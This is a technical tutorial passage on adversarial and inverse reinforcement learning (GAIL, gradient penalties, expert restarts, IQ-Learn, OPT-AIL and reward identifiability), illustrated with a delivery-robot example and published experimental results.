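"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested its method, GAIL, on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance, however many demonstrations it had. It matched the expert on a 3D humanoid, where behaviour cloning never exceeded 60 per cent of the expert's performance. Two methods with linear rewards, one restricting the reward weights to a ball and the other to a simplex, did worse than random actions on a four-legged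 robot. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one simple reaching task. GAIL saved only on demonstrations, since it needed about as much practice as training the expert from the true reward had taken.

### Two Lipschitz conditions

When the expert and the learner never visit the same places, the Jensen–Shannon divergence does not measure how far apart they are. Suppose the expert drives along the centre of a path and the learner drives to one side of it. A perfect discriminator D is 1 on the expert's line and 0 on the learner's, so the divergence is 1.386 whether the learner is ten metres away or ten centimetres, and the reward need not indicate which way to move. If the rewards are instead restricted to be Lipschitz in their input, with a constant of 1 per metre, the largest gap is the Wasserstein distance, which is 10 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The reward that attains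 this gap falls steadily with distance from the centre, so it rises with every step the learner takes towards the expert.

Smoothness in the state-action inputs therefore gives the policy a usable signal. The Lipschitz bound in the parameters, which limits regret, is a separate condition, and a reward can satisfy either without the other. For example, suppose r(x) = tanh(wx), where x is the distance past a kerb, between -1 and 1 metres. Changing w by 0.01 changes the reward by at most 0.01 at any x, but when w = 100, the reward rises at a rate of 100 per metre at the kerb. Conversely, a reward that is the same in every state but jumps from 0 to 1 when its parameter crosses zero is smooth in its inputs but not Lipschitz in its parameter.

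### Gradient penalties

The usual way to encourage smoothness in the inputs comes from generative adversarial networks, image generators that train against a discriminator. Their Wasserstein version drops the log loss and maximises the plain difference between two averages over functions with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Its first implementation kept the network's weights within a fixed range, which tended to make training harder. A later one added a gradient penalty to the loss:

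λ × average of (‖∇D‖ − 1)²

Here ∇D is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its inputs, and the average is taken over random points on straight lines between real and generated samples.

Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, add this penalty to a version of GAIL, with λ = 10. They keep the log loss, so they use the smoothness condition without minimising the Wasserstein distance. The penalty acts only at the sampled points, so it encourages smoothness in some regions but does not guarantee it in any of them.

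Even when the slope of D is limited, the reward can be much steeper than D. The reward −log(1 − D) has slope ‖∇D‖/(1 − D), which is close to the slope of D when D is near 0, as it usually is for a new learner. At D = ½, this reward is twice as steep as D. The reward log D has slope ‖∇D‖/D, so at D = 0.01 it is a hundred times as steep as D. Blondé and colleagues suggest that this steepness is why log D worked poorly in their tests.

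A smooth reward can also keep the value function smooth. If the reward has Lipschitz constant δ, and a small difference in state and action grows by at most a factor m in each step, then the reward t steps later differs by at most δmᵗ per unit of initial difference. Summing these differences with the discount gives the value function a Lipschitz constant of at most δ/(1 − γm), provided γm is below 1. Blondé and colleagues' theorem has a smaller constant, equivalent to δ/√(1 − γ²m²), but that bound cannot hold in general. For example, if the state never changes (m = 1) and the reward is δ times the state, the value function has a slope of 100δ at γ = 0.99, while their bound is about 7.1δ. When γm exceeds 1, as it can where a small nudge topples a robot, even a very smooth reward may produce a value function that changes abruptly.

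### How much smoothness a learner needs

Blondé and colleagues argued that the learned reward must vary smoothly with its input when the learner reuses old data. They trained simulated robots from at most ten demonstrations, keeping one in every 20 recorded steps. Each experiment ran for 12 or 48 hours on 16 parallel workers, with five random seeds. Without the gradient penalty, the learner collected almost no reward. Spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer's weights to limit how much the layer can amplify changes in its input, helped slightly. Adding random noise to the expert labels helped more, but the learner still scored far below the expert. With the gradient penalty, it came close to the expert. With a different discriminator loss, which treats the learner's data as unlabelled, the learner stalled at about 1,000 points on a hopping robot, compared with the expert's 4,112.

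Their explanation is that a discriminator can memorise the recorded pairs and so produce narrow peaks in the reward. The learner's value estimates then develop peaks too, because the algorithm fits each estimate to the reward plus another estimate. Averaging over whole trips would flatten the peaks. This explanation fits the results of the same comparison without reuse of old data, where the learner reached the expert's level with or without the penalty, and sooner without it on two tasks.

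In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested the claim on a much larger scale. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks with 11 demonstrations each, setting over 50 design options at random. For each option they reported the 95th percentile of performance, which is roughly what a practitioner could expect after trying 13 random configurations. Spectral normalisation did best overall. The gradient penalty did slightly worse, about as well as dropout and weight decay, two common ways to stop a classifier from memorising its data. On the four easiest tasks, including three on which Blondé and colleagues had found the penalty essential, agents performed excellently without any regulariser.

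Tuning probably explains the difference. Blondé and colleagues used a single set of training settings, while Orsini and colleagues found that an unregularised discriminator needs a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Blondé and colleagues later replied that dropout and weight decay also make a network smoother, only less directly. This is a reasonable account of those two methods, but it doesn't explain the runs with no regulariser. Together, the results suggest that the discriminator must be kept from separating the expert and learner too sharply or too soon. A gradient penalty and a very low discriminator learning rate are both dependable ways to do this.

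Orsini and colleagues also found that results on machine-made demonstrations transfer poorly to human ones. On the two tasks with human recordings, regularisation mattered more, smaller discriminators did better, and hiding the expert's actions from the discriminator helped. The humans had decided when a task was finished, whereas the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so the learner may have been unable to match the demonstrations exactly. The reward −log(1 − D) worked best on these tasks. Orsini and colleagues suspect this is because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded, so no single mismatch can dominate it.

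Smoothing the discriminator can also do harm. *DecompGAIL* (2025) trains simulated traffic to behave like recorded traffic. Gradient penalties modestly improved an older baseline, whose discriminator reacted to irrelevant interactions between other vehicles. In the stronger model, which removes that problem, the same penalties made movement slightly more realistic but lowered realism overall. Collisions and leaving the road are abrupt events, which a discriminator with a small Lipschitz constant detects less well. A designer therefore has to consider whether the true reward changes abruptly before smoothing the learned one.

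### Reusing old learner data

An accurate reward update needs fresh trips from the current policy, which are expensive. Many methods store earlier trips in a replay buffer and reuse them. The update then compares the expert with a mixture of past policies:

J(expert, r) − average of J(π, r) over the last N policies

Chen, Giammarino and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, prove that this still converges over K rounds, without correcting for the age of the data, if N grows more slowly than √K. The policy takes steps of order 1/√K, so policies N rounds apart differ by at most about N/√K, which goes to zero as K grows. For the robot with K = 10,000, their step size is 0.0148. Over ten rounds the odds between any two routes can change by a factor of at most 1.16, so data from ten rounds ago is nearly as good as new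 data.

The proof covers reward tables and linear rewards but not neural networks, and it assumes unlimited demonstrations. In practice, people use the method well outside these conditions. Orsini and colleagues got the best results by drawing the learner's examples from the largest buffer possible.

A large buffer can hide a failure, though. Suppose roadworks close the side street again and the expert chooses between A and B by tossing a coin. If the learner always took A in the first half of the buffer and has always taken B since, the buffer matches the expert exactly. The best discriminator then outputs ½ everywhere, even though the current policy never takes A.

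### Signs of failure

A saturated discriminator separates the expert from the learner almost perfectly, so its loss is close to zero. With the reward −log(1 − D), the learner then receives almost no reward in any state it visits. Raising D from 0.01 to 0.02 adds only about 0.01 to the reward, which gives little signal for improving the policy. A lower learning rate, a smaller discriminator or one of the regularisers above usually helps.

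A discriminator loss near its chance value does not prove success either. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table game with magnetic pegs and a ball, the discriminator's loss settled at about 0.68 and its accuracy at 55 to 60 per cent. Training looked stable, but the learner played badly. When the researchers probed the discriminator, they found that its logit fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball. It had learned a sensible feature, but the logit's range was too narrow for the policy to use. For discriminators that judge text, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses several discriminator steps per policy step to guard against undertraining.

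Returns that swing from round to round suggest that the policy keeps adjusting to a changing reward, as when the robot alternated between A and B. Blondé and colleagues saw such swings late in training when they applied the gradient penalty at noisy points around the expert's or the learner's samples. The noise had a fixed size, so as the learner approached the expert, fewer of the penalised points fell between them. Penalising points on the lines joining expert and learner samples gave higher and steadier returns.

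The sign of the reward can also lead the learner to prolong or shorten an episode, whatever the expert does. Suppose the expert completes the robot's trip in 60 steps and the time limit is 1,000 steps. The reward −log(1 − D) is positive at every step. A perfect imitation, with D = ½, scores 60 × 0.693, or about 42, but a robot that loiters until the time limit without arriving scores about 105 even if D is only 0.1 throughout. The reward log D is negative at every step, so the perfect trip scores about −42, while crashing on the first step scores −4.6 even if D is 0.01 there. The logit can be positive or negative, which weakens the bias but doesn't remove it.

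The standard remedy is to add an absorbing state, an artificial state that an episode enters when it ends early and stays in until the time limit. Both the expert's and the learner's episodes include it, so the discriminator also scores the time after an early end, and stopping early no longer automatically avoids penalties or forfeits rewards. In half of Orsini and colleagues' tasks, episodes could vary in length and longer ones tended to be better. Without the absorbing state, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other rewards on these tasks. Adding the state removed this advantage, because much of the reward's apparent success at imitation had come from a bonus for staying upright.

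## Training the policy against a changing reward

Each reward update changes the learner's task, so the policy has to change as well. Updating the policy usually takes more resources than updating the reward, because the learner improves by acting repeatedly in a simulator or the real environment. A designer can solve the new reinforcement learning problem completely in every round or take a small step towards its solution. A designer can also define the reward and the policy through a single function, so that they change together.

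### Full solutions and small steps

If the learner fully solves the reinforcement learning problem for each reward, its policy is a best response to that reward. The policy error, which is the average gap between expert and learner under the rewards the learner trained on, is then at most zero, so the guarantee holds as long as the reward updates have low regret. Swamy and colleagues call this the dual approach.

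In the primal approach, each round uses the reward that gives the largest gap between the expert and the current policy, and the policy changes by a no-regret update. The reward error is then at most zero, since the true reward cannot give a larger gap than the chosen one. The guarantee instead requires the policy to have low regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight. If the learner can represent the expert's policy, low regret also keeps it from performing much worse than the expert. Either the policy or the reward has to change slowly, or the two can cycle, as the robot did between routes A and B.

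A common small step multiplies the old policy's probabilities by exp(ηQ) and rescales them, where Q is the value of each action under the current reward. For a single choice with rewards between 0 and 1, a standard bound on the average policy error over K rounds is

D/(ηK) + η/2

where D is the relative entropy of the expert's policy from the starting policy. If the robot starts by taking all three routes equally often and the expert always takes C, D is log 3, or about 1.10. With K = 100, the best step size is 0.148 and the bound is also 0.148. If the algorithm breaks ties in favour of equal weights, the true gap averages about 0.07 over the run, and the robot ends up taking C on 91 per cent of trips.

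In the first round, the best response to equal weights would have been route C. The robot can find this by comparing three routes, but finding a best response in a long task can take millions of steps of practice. A small policy update needs only an estimate of the current policy's values.

### Searching where the expert never goes

Finding a best response to the current reward is often more than the guarantee requires. When the reward counts only speed, the expert's route scores 0.7 and route A scores 1. The extra 0.3 has no lasting benefit, because a later reward will penalise route A for ignoring pedestrians. As Ren and colleagues point out, the expert has to outscore the learner under the chosen reward but doesn't have to be optimal under it. In a long task, finding the optimum can require searching states the expert never visits.

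Swamy and colleagues use a tree of choices to show how much practice this search can take. Every junction has b exits, every path passes T junctions and no two paths ever meet. Each candidate reward gives 1 for reaching one particular end point and 0 for the rest. The expert always takes the leftmost exit. With two exits and 20 junctions there are 1,048,576 end points, and the learner may have to try nearly all of them to find the one that is rewarded. Swamy and colleagues prove that both the dual and the primal approach can need of order bᵀ steps of practice to get within half of the best possible return. The demonstrations already contain the right path, but standard policy training doesn't use them.

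The problem remains with smaller steps, because the learner still has to find some reward before it can improve. In Ren and colleagues' experiments with a small-step method, changes to the reward repeatedly created new performance gaps between expert and learner during the first 100,000 steps of practice, even as the learner slowly improved.

### Restarting from the expert's states

Swamy and colleagues solve this by starting practice episodes in states taken from the demonstrations. One version works backwards. For a given reward, it places the learner at the last junction on the expert's path, tries each exit, fixes the best choice and moves back one junction. In the tree, if the reward is at the expert's end point, this takes two trials at each of 20 junctions, or 40 short runs. If the reward is anywhere else, the expert scores 0, so the learner can match the expert without finding the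 reward.

In general, each of the T stages needs at most on the order of T³b²/ε² practice steps, times the logarithm of the number of policies and rewards. The number of practice steps therefore grows polynomially with the trip length instead of exponentially. A second version trains one policy for the whole trip, restarting it at a random point on the expert's path.

The drawback is that errors can compound. In the earlier cliff example, suppose the learner has a 10 per cent chance of stepping off at the start of a 100-step trip, and makes no other mistakes. The training error is 0.1 at one of the 100 stages and zero at the rest, so it averages 0.001. But every real trip starts at the cliff, and a fall can lose the learner up to 100 points, so the average loss is about 10. With average error ε, the loss can reach εT², and Swamy and colleagues prove that this bound is tight.

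The worst case is the same as for behaviour cloning, but practice often helps. For example, suppose an expert on a three-lane road stays in the middle, and only the bottom lane is bad. The learner's policy for the second step sometimes drifts down a lane. A behaviour cloner still copies the expert's first move, so any drift puts it in the bottom lane. A learner that practises with its own later policy learns to move up first, so the same drift only takes it back to the middle.

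To limit compounding errors, Swamy and colleagues' FILTER method starts some training episodes from expert states and the rest from ordinary starting states. The learned policy falls short of the expert by at most the smaller of εT² and ε′T, where T is the episode length, ε is the error on episodes started from expert states, and ε′ is the error on ordinary episodes. They could not prove that training on the mixture makes either error small.

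Each learner received 25 demonstrations on five simulated tasks. In the walking tasks, the simulator sometimes replaced the learner's action with a random one, because cloning would otherwise have matched the expert. FILTER found good policies much faster than the standard method on four of the five tasks. Restarting half the time worked best for walking, and restarting every time worked best in mazes, where exploration is harder. Ren and colleagues later reported that the strongest maze results had also used expert data in policy training, which the original paper did not mention, and that FILTER scored zero in their own maze tests.

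Restarts need a simulator that can start from any state, and they work poorly if the learner cannot do what the expert did. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot learning to dunk a basketball. A robot that can't jump high enough gains nothing from practising near the rim and would do better to learn a layup. The paper recommends adding restarts from states visited by a policy within the learner's abilities, such as those recorded from a weaker robot with the same body. The benefit depends on how well those states cover the ones that the best policy the learner can carry out would visit.

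### Competing with the expert

Ren and colleagues' guarantee holds for any policy-training method that does at least as well as the expert on average over the rounds. In round 2 of the robot's earlier run, the weights were (−0.15, 0.35), so B was worth 0.35 and C was worth 0.14. A learner that took C would have met this requirement exactly, without looking for B.

Hybrid inverse reinforcement learning meets this requirement by mixing the expert's data with the learner's own when it trains the policy. The simpler version, HyPE, fits a value function to both kinds of data and uses it to improve the policy. The learner can see from the expert's data where good states lead, so it explores less, and it never has to restart from an arbitrary state. With M policy updates per round, the policy error is of order T²/√M, so keeping it linear in T takes about T² updates per round. This bound assumes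 that the learner can represent the expert's policy and that the environment and the value functions meet strong conditions.

The other version, HyPER, also learns a model of the environment from the mixed data. It can then restart from expert states inside the model, even if the real environment doesn't allow this. Errors in the model add to the policy error and can also grow with T².

On simulated walking tasks with 64 demonstrations and occasional random actions, HyPE and HyPER scored highest, and their lead grew as the tasks got harder. HyPER used 150,000 steps of real practice, while the other methods that practised used a million. In a large maze, earlier interactive methods scored zero. HyPE made some progress but needed restarts to beat cloning. HyPER beat cloning without real restarts, and matched it with about a tenth of the practice that HyPE needed with restarts.

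### One function for reward and policy

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid alternating between two players. They use the earlier equations for the soft-optimal policy in reverse. With β set to 1, any value function Q determines the smoothed maximum V and the policy π as before, and it also determines a reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]

The policy π is exactly soft-optimal for the reward r, so no separate policy search is necessary. The algorithm adjusts Q to maximise

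E[φ(r(s, a)) over the expert's visits] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)]

where φ(x) = x − x²/(4α) keeps the rewards small and s₀ is the starting state. Apart from this penalty, the objective is the regularised min-max loss with its sign reversed, averaged over steps.

For a single choice with no penalty, the objective equals the average log-probability of the expert's choices, so the method reduces to behavioural cloning. In longer tasks, the objective also accounts for the consequences of each action through V(s′), the value of the next state.

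The objective is concave in the values of Q, but not in the parameters of a neural network that computes them, so the guarantee holds only if the class of value functions is rich enough and the optimisation over it succeeds. With continuous actions, V is impractical to compute exactly, so Garg and colleagues train a separate policy network to approximate π. The approximation reintroduces some policy error.

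The table gives their average returns after training on one demonstration.

| Simulated task | GAIL | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,080 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

On the hopping task, the rewards IQ-Learn recovered had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. Ren and colleagues got much worse results in their noisier tests, where IQ-Learn performed worse than cloning on some tasks and was unstable on others. They suspect that the method struggles because Q has to account for the randomness of the environment. The penalty may contribute, because squaring a reward estimated from one sampled next state overstates the square by γ² times the variance of V(s′), on average. This excess disappears only when V(s′) is certain.

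Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they may not transfer to an environment with different dynamics. Swamy and colleagues argue that it is inefficient to learn the dynamics as part of Q and then subtract them to obtain the reward.

### Optimistic values in an unknown environment

A learner without expert restarts or a model still needs a reason to try unfamiliar actions. In OPT-AIL, Xu and colleagues provide one by choosing optimistic value estimates. The Bellman error of Q is the difference between Q(s, a) and the reward plus the best value of the next state. In each round, the policy step picks the Q that minimises

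(squared Bellman errors on all past trips, minus the smallest achievable) − λ × (best value of Q at the start)

and then takes the action with the highest Q in every state. The subtraction inside the brackets is there because random transitions produce squared errors even when Q is correct.

Suppose the robot has tried only routes A and B, and found both worth 0.5. No past trip contradicts a high value for C, so the second term raises C's estimated value. The robot tries C next and learns that it is worth 0.7. Without this optimism, a robot that gave untried routes a value of zero would never try C.

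The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The true reward is realisable.
- The class of value functions contains the optimal one for every candidate reward.
- The class is Bellman complete, which means that taking any member as the value of the next state, and adding the current reward, gives another member. Enlarging a class can break this condition.
- The environment has a low generalised eluder coefficient, d. This number is small if fitting past trips well soon leads to accurate predictions for new ones.

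OPT-AIL then needs on the order of T⁴d/ε² practice trips, multiplied by the logarithm of the covering numbers of the two classes. Halving ε takes about four times as many trips, and doubling T takes about 16 times as many if d stays the same. Errors from imperfectly optimising the reward and Q add to the final gap. The tree does not contradict this polynomial bound, because the tree's coefficient grows with the number of end points. In deterministic environments, the practice needed by Li and colleagues' model-based method grows only in proportion to 1/ε, if the bound counts the error in optimising the reward separately.

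Xu and colleagues compared a neural version of OPT-AIL with IQ-Learn, FILTER, HyPE, behavioural cloning and one other method on eight simulated control tasks from the DMControl benchmark. They gave each learner one to ten demonstrations and 500,000 steps of practice, and repeated each run with five random seeds. OPT-AIL matched or beat the other methods on every task. With one demonstration, it was the only method to reach or approach the expert's level on tasks such as spinning an object with a finger, running and hopping.

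### Pretraining the policy and the reward

Starting from a behaviour-cloned policy to save practice has brought little benefit, because the policy often gets worse as soon as training begins. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, attribute this to the random initial reward, which misdirects training even when a good initial policy has reduced the policy error. In their bound, the error from the initial reward is divided by the number of rounds, so it matters most early in training.

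Their solution, CoPT-AIL, uses the cloned policy twice, once as the initial policy and once, through its log-probabilities, as the initial reward. If the expert is soft-optimal with β = 1, then

log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s)

When these terms are summed over a trip, each V cancels on average with the one from the next step, leaving only the value of the starting state. That value is the same for every policy, so the performance gap between any two policies is the same under log π as under the true reward. A reward that differs from the true one in this way is called a shaping reward.

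For other values of β, the log-probabilities must be multiplied by β. With the robot's 80–10–10 expert and β = 0.1, the resulting reward for C is 0.208 higher than for A and B, compared with a true difference of 0.2.

The proof covers only tasks with finitely many states and actions. Its bound also grows with the largest ratio between how often the clone and the expert visit any state. This ratio can be very large if the clone drifts into states the expert almost never reaches.

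In tests on eight DMControl tasks with three seeds, CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as the earlier methods, and on four tasks it approached the expert's level with much less interaction with the environment. When only the policy was pretrained, learning was about as slow as with no pretraining and was unstable on two tasks. The comparison included IQ-Learn, FILTER and HyPE but not OPT-AIL.

### Telling a weak policy from a wrong reward

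Policy error adds directly to the bound on the true gap, and running more rounds does not remove it. When practice starts from expert states, small errors can also compound. With unlimited demonstrations and a finite list of N rewards, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that

true gap ≤ T × ability error + T² × training error + T√(log N / K)

The ability error measures how much more the learner could improve at the expert's states if it could take any action, not just those its policy class allows. With T = 100 and a training error of 0.001, the middle term is 10. More accurate policy training reduces this term, and more rounds reduce only the last term. Neither reduces the ability error. Since a trip with rewards of at most 1 can't lose more than T, the bound is informative only if the ability error is well below 1.

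To find out whether the policy or the reward has failed, a designer can freeze the reward, continue training the policy, and compare the expert and the learner under that reward. Freezing matters because each reward update is meant to put the expert ahead, so a gap during normal training is not a sign of failure. Suppose the robot keeps taking A. If the frozen weights are (0.5, 0.5), the expert scores 0.7 and the robot 0.5, so the policy has failed to optimise the reward. If they are (0.8, 0.2), the robot scores 0.8 and the expert 0.7, so the policy has optimised the reward but the reward is wrong.

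If the policy is at fault, starting it from states in the expert's demonstrations helps locate the problem. A learner that succeeds from late in a demonstration but not from the normal start probably has trouble exploring or reaching those later states. If it also fails from late in the demonstration, it may lack the expert's abilities, or the training code may be faulty. The code can be checked by training on a simple hand-written reward.

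A designer can also test the reward before training a policy on it. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, learned rewards for placing components on computer chips and measured how often each reward scored the expert's placement above randomly chosen legal ones. A reward trained on pairwise preferences did so 99 to 100 per cent of the time on the two training chips. On a very different chip, its rate was 9 per cent, no better than a random model's, while the rate for a reward from IQ-Learn was 38 per cent.

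This test can be misleading, because an expert may accept a low reward now for a higher one later. On that same unfamiliar chip, the policy trained on the preference-based reward achieved shorter wiring and better timing than the one trained on the IQ-Learn reward, but more congestion. On one of the training chips, the preference-based reward was more accurate (99 per cent against 77 for IQ-Learn), but its policy's layout broke 59 design rules, compared with 18 for the IQ-Learn policy and 17 for the expert.

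## What the learned reward does and does not tell you

The procedure produces a collection of policies and a sequence of rewards. Once the largest gap falls below the tolerance, the designer has to decide which of these to keep. The small gap guarantees something different about the policies than about the rewards.

In the earlier roadworks example, the expert tossed a coin between routes A and B while the robot alternated between them, starting with A. The table compares the options after 100 rounds. The true weights are (0.8, 0.2), so the expert earns 0.5 per trip.

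| What the designer keeps | What the robot does | Return | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of all the policies | A or B by coin toss | 0.5 | Close to the expert under every candidate reward |
| One policy, chosen by inspection | A or B, as the inspector decides | 0.8 or 0.2 | For each candidate reward, some policy in the collection is close to the expert |
| Last policy | B | 0.2 | None, unless its own largest gap is small |
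| Averaged reward, used to train a new policy | B | 0.2 | The expert is nearly optimal under this reward |

Policy A performs better than the expert, but only an inspector who can recognise good behaviour can choose it. The last policy needs a separate check. It has the same guarantee as the mixture if its feature expectations lie within the tolerance of the expert's, but B's are 0.71 away, which is outside that tolerance.

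The guarantee for the averaged reward, r̄, follows from the regret bound, because the best achievable return is a convex function of the reward. If the reward class includes the zero reward and the learner trains best responses, then

max over policies of J(π, r̄) − J(expert, r̄) ≤ (1/K) Σᵢ [ J(πᵢ, rᵢ) − J(expert, rᵢ) ] ≤ regret/K

The expert is nearly optimal under r̄, but very different policies may score just as well or slightly better. With a step size of 0.5, the averaged weights in the roadworks example are (−0.125, 0.125). The expert scores 0 under these weights and B scores 0.125, so a robot trained on them from scratch always takes B. Smaller steps shrink the difference in score, but the robot still always takes B. With entropy regularisation, it would only take B some of the time.

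### Zero gap with the wrong weights

Even a gap of zero does not identify the reward. With all three routes open, C is the best route whenever w₂/w₁ is between 3/7 and 7/3. If the weights sum to 1, this means any weight on speed from 0.3 to 0.7. One recorded trip by an optimal expert rules out weights outside that range, but more trips with the same routes open would not narrow it.

Suppose gradient ascent starts with weights (0.4, 0.2). Under these weights C is worth 0.42, A 0.4 and B 0.2, so the learner takes C in the first round. Its feature expectations equal the expert's, so the update is zero and the weights stay at (0.4, 0.2) instead of moving towards the true (0.5, 0.5). The learner matches the expert under a reward that weights speed twice as heavily as distance from pedestrians.

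In this town the mistake doesn't reduce the true reward the robot earns. But suppose a second town has only two routes, which score (1, 0) and (0.4, 1). Under the learned weights they are worth 0.4 and 0.36, so the robot takes the first. Under the true weights they are worth 0.5 and 0.7, so the robot loses 0.2 on every trip.

The reward is somewhat ambiguous in every task. A reward of zero everywhere makes all policies optimal, including the expert's. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a reward that gives credit only for the expert's action in each state also fits perfectly, but it only restates what the expert did. Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. Adding a constant to every step also leaves it unchanged if all episodes have the same length, but *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*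 (2026) warns that it can change behaviour otherwise. Like the reward −log(1 − D), a positive constant could make the robot loiter.

### Potential-based shaping

Another source of ambiguity is harder to notice. Let Φ, called a potential, be any function that assigns a number to each state. Potential-based shaping changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

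If the potential is zero at the end of a trip, these terms cancel to leave only the potential of the starting state, as with the log-probability reward in CoPT-AIL. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, −E[Φ(s₀)], so the performance gap stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that, apart from rescaling, no other change to a reward preserves the best policy under all possible dynamics.

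Suppose the robot reaches a junction where a left turn leads to the customer's street and a right turn leads to a dead end, which ends the trip. The true reward is 1 for delivering the parcel, with no discounting. Let Φ be 1 at the junction and in the customer's street, and 0 everywhere else.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 0 |
| Turn right | 0 | −1 |
| Deliver the parcel | 1 | 0 |

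Under both rewards, turning left and delivering earns 1 more than turning right. But someone reading the shaped reward would conclude that the operator dislikes right turns and doesn't care about deliveries.

Shaping can make a reward easier to learn from. In the table, the shaped reward penalises a wrong turn immediately, so the robot can choose correctly without planning ahead. However, *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains that the performance gap is the same with or without shaping, so standard methods do not favour rewards that are easier to learn from.

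The shaped reward fails if the next town is a mirror image of the first, with the customer's street on the right. Because the reward depends on the state and action, it still subtracts 1 for turning right, so the robot turns left into the dead end. If the reward instead depended on the next state and penalised entering the dead end, the potentials would still cancel and the robot would deliver the parcel.

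### Reading the weights as preferences

The theory of Abbeel and Ng guarantees nothing about the weights learned in their driving simulator, even those that look sensible, such as the +0.23 on collisions when the demonstrator tried to hit as many cars as possible. When the demonstrator kept to the middle lane, the weights were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right. The recording contains no evidence that the demonstrator disliked the right lane almost twice as much as the left, as these weights suggest, because the demonstrator spent the whole two minutes in the middle lane.

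Such numbers come from the projection method's update rule, which sets the weights to the expert's feature expectations minus those of a mixture of earlier policies. A large negative weight on the right lane means that the earlier policies spent more time there than the demonstrator did. If the weights on the five road positions (three lanes and the ground on either side) are differences between two sets of time shares, they should add up to zero, because each set adds up to 1. The published weights do so in all five styles, apart from rounding.

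On Arbital, Paul Christiano compares the method with mimicry and describes the learned reward as a classifier that separates the expert from every policy found so far. The learner then tries to fool this classifier. Christiano gives the example of a video game in which the expert sometimes collects a star but the learner cannot learn to do so. Collecting the star is then enough to identify the expert. A learner trained on this classifier may chase stars and finish with very few points, even if it could have matched the expert's score. To fix this, Christiano suggests that the expert inspect the classifier and demonstrate the game again without collecting stars.

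Christiano also argues that the method never outperforms the expert and reproduces every quirk that the features can measure. This is true of a mixture that matches all the expert's feature expectations, but not when the designer knows the signs of the weights, which is why the robot could outperform the expert by taking the cycle path.

### The same environment and a new one

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows exactly which rewards remain possible when the expert's policy is known perfectly. If the expert is soft-optimal, two rewards produce the same policy only if they differ by shaping and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution changes the rewards for particular next states but keeps the average reward for each state and action the same.

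If the lorry blocks the side street on three days in ten, a reward of 1 for a clear street and 0 for a blocked one averages 0.7, the same as a flat reward of 0.7 for choosing the street. If the lorry came on six days in ten, the first reward would average only 0.4, so route A would be better at 0.5, but under the flat reward the side street would still be better at 0.7.

In the original environment, none of this matters if the expert is soft-optimal, because all the rewards that fit its behaviour rank every policy in the same order. If the expert always takes the best action, its behaviour shows which policies are best but usually not how the others compare. For example, C ranks first under both the weights (0.4, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5), but A ranks ahead of B only under (0.4, 0.2). The difference could matter even in the same town if the robot were too wide for the side street and had to choose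 between A and B.

Skalse and Abate prove that no such guarantee is possible for a new environment, even if the dynamics change only slightly and in a single state. Some of the rewards that fit the expert are then as far apart as the paper's distance measure allows. The same is true if the discount factor changes, provided the agent's actions affect where it goes. This happens because a potential can be arbitrarily large. If the change in dynamics makes an action lead to a different state one time in a hundred, and the potentials of the two states differ by 1,000, shaping leaves an error of 10, when a delivery is worth only 1.

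This is a worst case over every possible reward. A reward class with a few features and bounded weights excludes such large potentials, so transfer to a similar environment can still work well. But the designer has to rely on the reward class for this, because the expert's behaviour alone doesn't guarantee good transfer.

### What extra information can recover

Cao and colleagues describe all the rewards that fit a soft-optimal policy π. Rearranging the equations for that policy gives

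r(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives a different reward with the same policy, and v is the value function under that reward. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. One unknown therefore remains for each state. In the robot's single choice of route, the only unknown is a constant, so the expert's choice frequencies reveal how much better C is than A if β is known. Longer tasks require more information.

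One option is to add a normalisation, as economists do (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026). A common choice is to set the reward of one action to zero in every state. This picks out a single reward, but the wrong one if that action has hidden drawbacks or benefits. A deadline can also help if the reward stays the same over time, because the expert's behaviour as the deadline approaches can reveal how immediate and future rewards compare. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this determines the reward up to a constant.

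Demonstrations from a second environment can do the same. At the junction, let d be the reward for delivering and c the extra reward for turning left instead of right. In the original town, the expert's odds of turning left determine d + c, which is 1 for both the true reward (d = 1, c = 0) and the shaped one (d = 0, c = 1). In the mirrored town, the odds of turning right determine d − c, which is 1 for the true reward and −1 for the shaped one. Demonstrations from both towns together determine d and c.

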